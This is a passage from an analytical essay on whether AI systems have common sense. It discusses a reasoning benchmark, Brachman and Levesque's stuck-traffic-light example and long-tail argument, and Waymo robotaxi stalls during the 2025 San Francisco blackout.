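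Tang's explanation resembles Brachman and Levesque's complaint about having knowledge without using it. Tang argues that the models have the information that a car must be present to be washed or repaired, but fail to apply it when a short distance suggests walking. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the wrong answers. It could be tested directly by asking each model separately whether the car has to be there.

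The scores are a poor measure of how often models blunder in ordinary use. Tang designed the questions to be hard for models, drawing the categories largely from failures that people had already reported. There is also no formal human baseline, only the assumption that an average adult would answer within seconds. This is doubtful for some categories. One relies on people's tendency to assume that a surgeon is a man, and another, on which the models averaged 95%, relies on how badly people judge exponential growth. All eight models failed three of the questions on every run, and without human answers it is hard to say whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are badly written.

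Larger models did little or no better than smaller ones of about the same age. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4o Mini, and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the much smaller Haiku 4.5 by only 3 points. Newer models did far better, as Alexander's cycle would predict, with GPT-5.4 beating GPT-4o by 31 points. Newer models differ in their data and training methods as well as their size, so these results support the claim that newer models will fix such errors more than the claim that larger ones will.

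Extra reasoning time raised scores by only about 3 points, which fits Brachman and Levesque's view that common sense does not come from long analysis. Tang gives more weight to the categories where extra time seemed to lower scores, but each category had only 15 answers per model, so a drop of 20 points is a difference of three answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably score higher. In July 2026, Stankovic, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, still described common sense in AI as an open problem.

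### From answers to whole tasks

A wrong answer about a rental car is stronger evidence that a model lacks common sense than a right answer is that the model has it. A system that can't use an everyday fact when a question requires it probably won't use the fact unprompted, but a system that answers correctly may still act foolishly.

In 2024 Brachman asked for overall sensible behaviour, and AI agents, which are language models set up to plan and act over many steps, offer a better test of that than any quiz. They now complete long programming jobs with little supervision, which they could hardly do if every unexpected error threw them off course. This counts against Brachman's blunter remarks of 2022. It is weaker evidence of common sense, because an agent can quickly find out whether its code works by running it, and Brachman and Levesque could fairly describe success in such a domain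 as expertise rather than common sense.

Even in his victory post, Alexander admitted that people were still much better at "a certain form of mental agency", though he thought they differed from AI only in degree. A month in an ordinary office job, with incomplete instructions and no automatic check on the results, would test an agent's common sense better than programming does.

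## A self-driving car at a traffic light that never changes

In the main example in *Machines Like Us*, an owner sends a self-driving car to collect some groceries. The car drives better than its owner, but on the way it comes to a traffic light stuck on red and waits there indefinitely. According to the Penguin Random House description of the book, the car's skill at avoiding obstacles, keeping to its lane and calculating routes is irrelevant here, because it doesn't help the car decide whether to keep waiting.

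Kautz gives a fuller account of what the car should do. After five minutes at the light, it should notice that something is wrong, which it can do only if it expects lights to change sooner. It then needs to work out why the light hasn't changed, because the right response depends on the cause. If the light is broken, the car can make a U-turn, go down a block and cross at the next intersection. But if the date is 4 July and a marching band is approaching, the city has probably closed the street for a parade. The next intersection may well be closed too, so the car needs a route that avoids the whole parade. If there isn't one, it can go to a similar store instead.

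An ordinary route planner can find another way to an address, but choosing a different store requires knowing that the address was only a means of getting groceries. It also requires knowing when a different store won't work, for example because the owner has already paid for an order at the first one.

### A trillion numbers

Brachman and Levesque argue that if a company added stuck lights to its cars' training examples, something else would go wrong, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen on a street. In the Nautilus extract, Levesque describes the usual way of building such systems as an engineering strategy in which engineers deal with the most common cases first, then with less common ones, and stop when the system handles perhaps 99.9% of them. Children learn to walk in much the same way, on floors before sand and ice. Levesque argues that the strategy fails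 when there is a long tail of rare cases, and he shows why with an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers.

The average of the collection is 100,000. Nearly all the numbers are tiny, but a thousand of them are around 100 trillion each. Someone who doesn't know this tries to estimate the average by drawing numbers at random. The first ten are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. After that, the estimate changes only when a much larger number turns up.

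| Numbers drawn | Largest so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 54 | 12 |
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| about 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| about 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| just over 1 billion | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

Between these jumps the average looks settled. It stays near 10,000 from the millionth draw to the billionth, and by then most people would be confident of it. The average still rises over time because each kind of very large number is a thousand times rarer than the one before but ten thousand times larger, and so adds ten times as much to the average. Even a billion draws have about a 37% chance of including none of the largest numbers.

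Levesque then supposes that each number comes from one simulation and gives the deaths in a year from a new technology. The technology would deal with a problem that kills 36,000 people a year, roughly the number of US road deaths in 2012. If the average is 10,000 deaths, the technology looks well worth having. If it is 100,000, the technology is a disaster, and a billion simulations might not reveal this.

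*Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* applies the same reasoning to driving data. A million lottery tickets would probably include no jackpot winner, and severe crashes are similarly rare per mile. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 200 million miles autonomously by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An event that happens on average once in a billion miles would have had only about a one-in-five chance of occurring in 200 million.

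### Can a system handle what it has never seen?

The example shows that a sample can badly mislead us about how dangerous something is. Brachman and Levesque further conclude in their book that a system whose expertise comes from sampling the past cannot deal reasonably with the real world. That doesn't follow from the numbers alone. In Levesque's collection, the small numbers contain no information about the very large ones, so nobody could infer from 2, 1 and 54 that 100 trillion would appear.

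Streets are different, because rare events there often combine familiar things. Almost no driver has seen Levesque's squirrel with a thimble, but drivers are familiar with squirrels and thimbles. A system that has learned about small animals, small objects and what can damage a car might respond correctly to a scene that doesn't appear in anyone's data. Human drivers do this, although they too have seen only a sample of past events.

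So the argument also needs the premise that neural networks learn patterns without learning the reusable parts. This is what Brachman means when he says they lack concepts, and it has to be tested by experiment. TechTalks already mentioned in 2022 that large networks could sometimes do tasks nobody had trained them to do. A current chatbot can readily suggest why a light might have stayed red for five minutes, and what the marching band has to do with it. But its training data may have included this example, and a car would have to reach the same conclusion unprompted, from what its cameras and microphones pick up.

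The long tail does make it hard to prove that a car can do this. If the odd events are missing from the training miles, they will mostly be missing from the test miles too, so a company would have to stage them.

### A model of the street

Brachman and Levesque propose giving the car knowledge in the form of symbols, divided into a world model that represents the current state of things and a conceptual model of generalisations for classifying them. The world model might record that this light has been red for five minutes and that the store is on the far side. The conceptual model might include the facts that traffic lights are machines, that machines break, and that a parade is an event that closes streets and often includes a band. The system would reason upward from its observations to an explanation, and downward from its goal to a plan.

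Many of the concepts are very basic. Kautz's summary includes physical things such as owls and lakes, non-physical things such as beliefs, and events, which change the properties of things over time. Brachman told TechTalks that he would leave perception, such as finding the traffic light in a camera image, to neural networks. He did not know whether people should write the rest by hand or have a system learn it.

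Kautz thinks a moderately proficient programmer could turn the book's algorithms into working code. But Brachman and Levesque offered them as a hypothesis for the field to try, and had no car that used them. In the book they asked what alternative there was to represented knowledge as a source of common sense, and answered "so far, none". The book came out in early 2022, and language models are now an obvious candidate.

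Kautz doubts that the book's algorithms would choose the right explanation. Any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations. The light may be broken, a fire engine may have overridden it, or the car's camera may be faulty. The book relies on defaults, which are assumptions that the usual case holds unless something indicates otherwise. According to Kautz, earlier systems of this kind failed because programmers had to write rules to break the tie between every set of competing explanations in every possible situation, and the number of rules became astronomical.

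Using probabilities avoids much of this work. In an invented example, a broken light is 100 times as likely as a parade to hold a driver up for five minutes, and drivers hear a band in half of the parade cases but in only one in 10,000 of the broken-light cases. Hearing a band then multiplies the odds of a parade by 5,000, from 100 to 1 against to 50 to 1 in favour. If it is a public holiday, the same arithmetic can raise the odds further, without anyone writing a separate rule for bands on public holidays. Kautz favours Bayesian networks, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which use diagrams to represent how the probability of one fact depends on others.

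Brachman and Levesque could reply that people don't do calculations at a traffic light and that common sense needs only a rough guess. But a system still needs a way to rank its guesses, and the book's defaults may not provide one that works outside small examples. Kautz's objection doesn't undermine the idea of concepts, since a Bayesian network also represents knowledge. Brachman may have come to agree. At his lecture for the Institute for Experiential AI, published with his answers in 2024, an audience member asked about his comment on combining principles with probabilities.

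### Reasons and advice

Brachman and Levesque argue that an autonomous system should be trusted only if it has reasons for what it does and can accept advice. In their 2022 conference paper, they complained that self-driving cars met neither condition. TechTarget illustrated the danger with a 2023 accident that led to a recall by Cruise. One of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had thrown the person into its path.

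The reasons have to come before the action and guide it, so an explanation that engineers piece together after an accident does not count. Language models can now write out their reasons before they act, which looks like what Levesque wanted, but the written reasons may not be what produces the action. One way to check is to change a reason and see whether the action changes. For example, a car that turned round because of a parade should consider going back when it learns that the parade is over.

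Brachman told TechTarget around early 2023 that people typically couldn't tell a neural network that there was "something quirky about this light" at a certain intersection. That was a fair description of a network that takes in only camera images, since it has no way to receive the sentence. A language model can take the sentence in its prompt and use it to predict what to write next, without any change to its weights. A program can also save the sentence and supply it again on the next trip.

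Brachman's 2024 version of the claim, that a system must isolate the specific belief that the advice concerns, is harder to judge. The sentence in the prompt is isolated, since anyone can read it, correct it, or delete it once the city has repaired the light. Any older belief that the light works normally is still somewhere in the weights, where the user has neither found nor changed it. But this may not matter if the model reliably follows the prompt. A tester could check whether it avoids that light, still relies on other lights, applies the advice hours later without a reminder, and stops applying it after the repair. A system that did all this would take advice well enough for Brachman and Levesque's practical purposes.

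So the original complaint is no longer true of all neural networks. Whether a particular robotaxi can take advice depends on what its makers have connected to the driving software.

### Dark lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's driverless cars stopped at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections. One resident found five of them crowded at the light outside his home.

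Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. The blackout produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the staff advise the cars on the safest action instead of steering them. The cars normally follow the advice.

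Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when the requests surged. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, but even if all of them had been at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no long stop.

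The consequences were still serious. According to an account of a 2 March 2026 city hearing published by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem was due to a shortage of remote staff.

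The blackout differs somewhat from the book's example. A light stuck on red looks normal, so the car has to work out from the long wait that something is wrong, whereas a dark light is plainly out of order. Waymo's cars already had a sensible rule for dark lights, and Waymo (2023) had reported learning from several broken lights at major San Francisco intersections during the previous winter's storms. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California loses power all the time.

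Remote staff were also part of the system. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo has not explained whether a neural network or a hand-written rule makes a car ask for confirmation, so the stalls are poor evidence about neural networks in particular.

The unanswered request resembles the stuck light more closely than the dark signals do. According to Waymo's filing, the cars wait until the staff respond, so when no response came they sat there, much as the car in the book waits for green. A person who asked for permission and got no answer, while everyone else was taking turns to cross, would soon take a turn too. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas similarly said that a car in this position should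 "trust its opinion and proceed" even without a reply.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a legal commentary written soon after the blackout, Smith suggests another possibility, that the staff may have replied but the cars rejected all of their suggestions. That would have been a failure to take advice. Waymo's explanation is that the replies were late.

Waymo has since made it possible to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the March hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to send queries about dark lights, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This is a small piece of advice in Brachman's sense, one fact from outside that changes what every car does. But engineers had to build a way to deliver that particular fact after the event, whereas a passenger can tell a human driver anything.

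### What the next surprise looks like

Six days before the blackout, a Waymo car reportedly stalled for 45 minutes at a small bridge in Venice, California, while a Christmas boat parade passed underneath. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Paralyzed By Venice Canal Parade* (2025) relied on a social media post for this account, but the incident closely resembles the parade in the book. Later, the Miami Herald described a video of three Waymos in Atlanta blocking one side of a street at a broken light that was flashing red. American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, so they would have stopped and then driven on. The Atlanta case is closer to the stuck light than anything in San Francisco, although its cause is unclear.

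Waymo's trouble with roadworks is better evidence for Brachman and Levesque, because the company had already tried to fix it. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo had spent six weeks updating its software after its cars went astray in freeway construction zones, and that the cars were due back on Bay Area freeways within days. In November, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that California had ordered them off again after more encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Roadworks aren't rare events, but the cones and trucks are arranged differently at each site, and the update evidently didn't cover enough of the variations.

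None of this shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The company says its safety data show they already make roads safer, and a car could do that without common sense, by never being drunk or distracted. To justify keeping such cars off the road, Brachman and Levesque would have to show that the rare failures, like the giants in Levesque's collection, are bad enough to outweigh the everyday gains. Koopman's example of such a failure is an earthquake in which thousands of stopped robotaxis block the roads. More miles of ordinary driving would reveal little about that risk, and Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold disaster drills with city officials.
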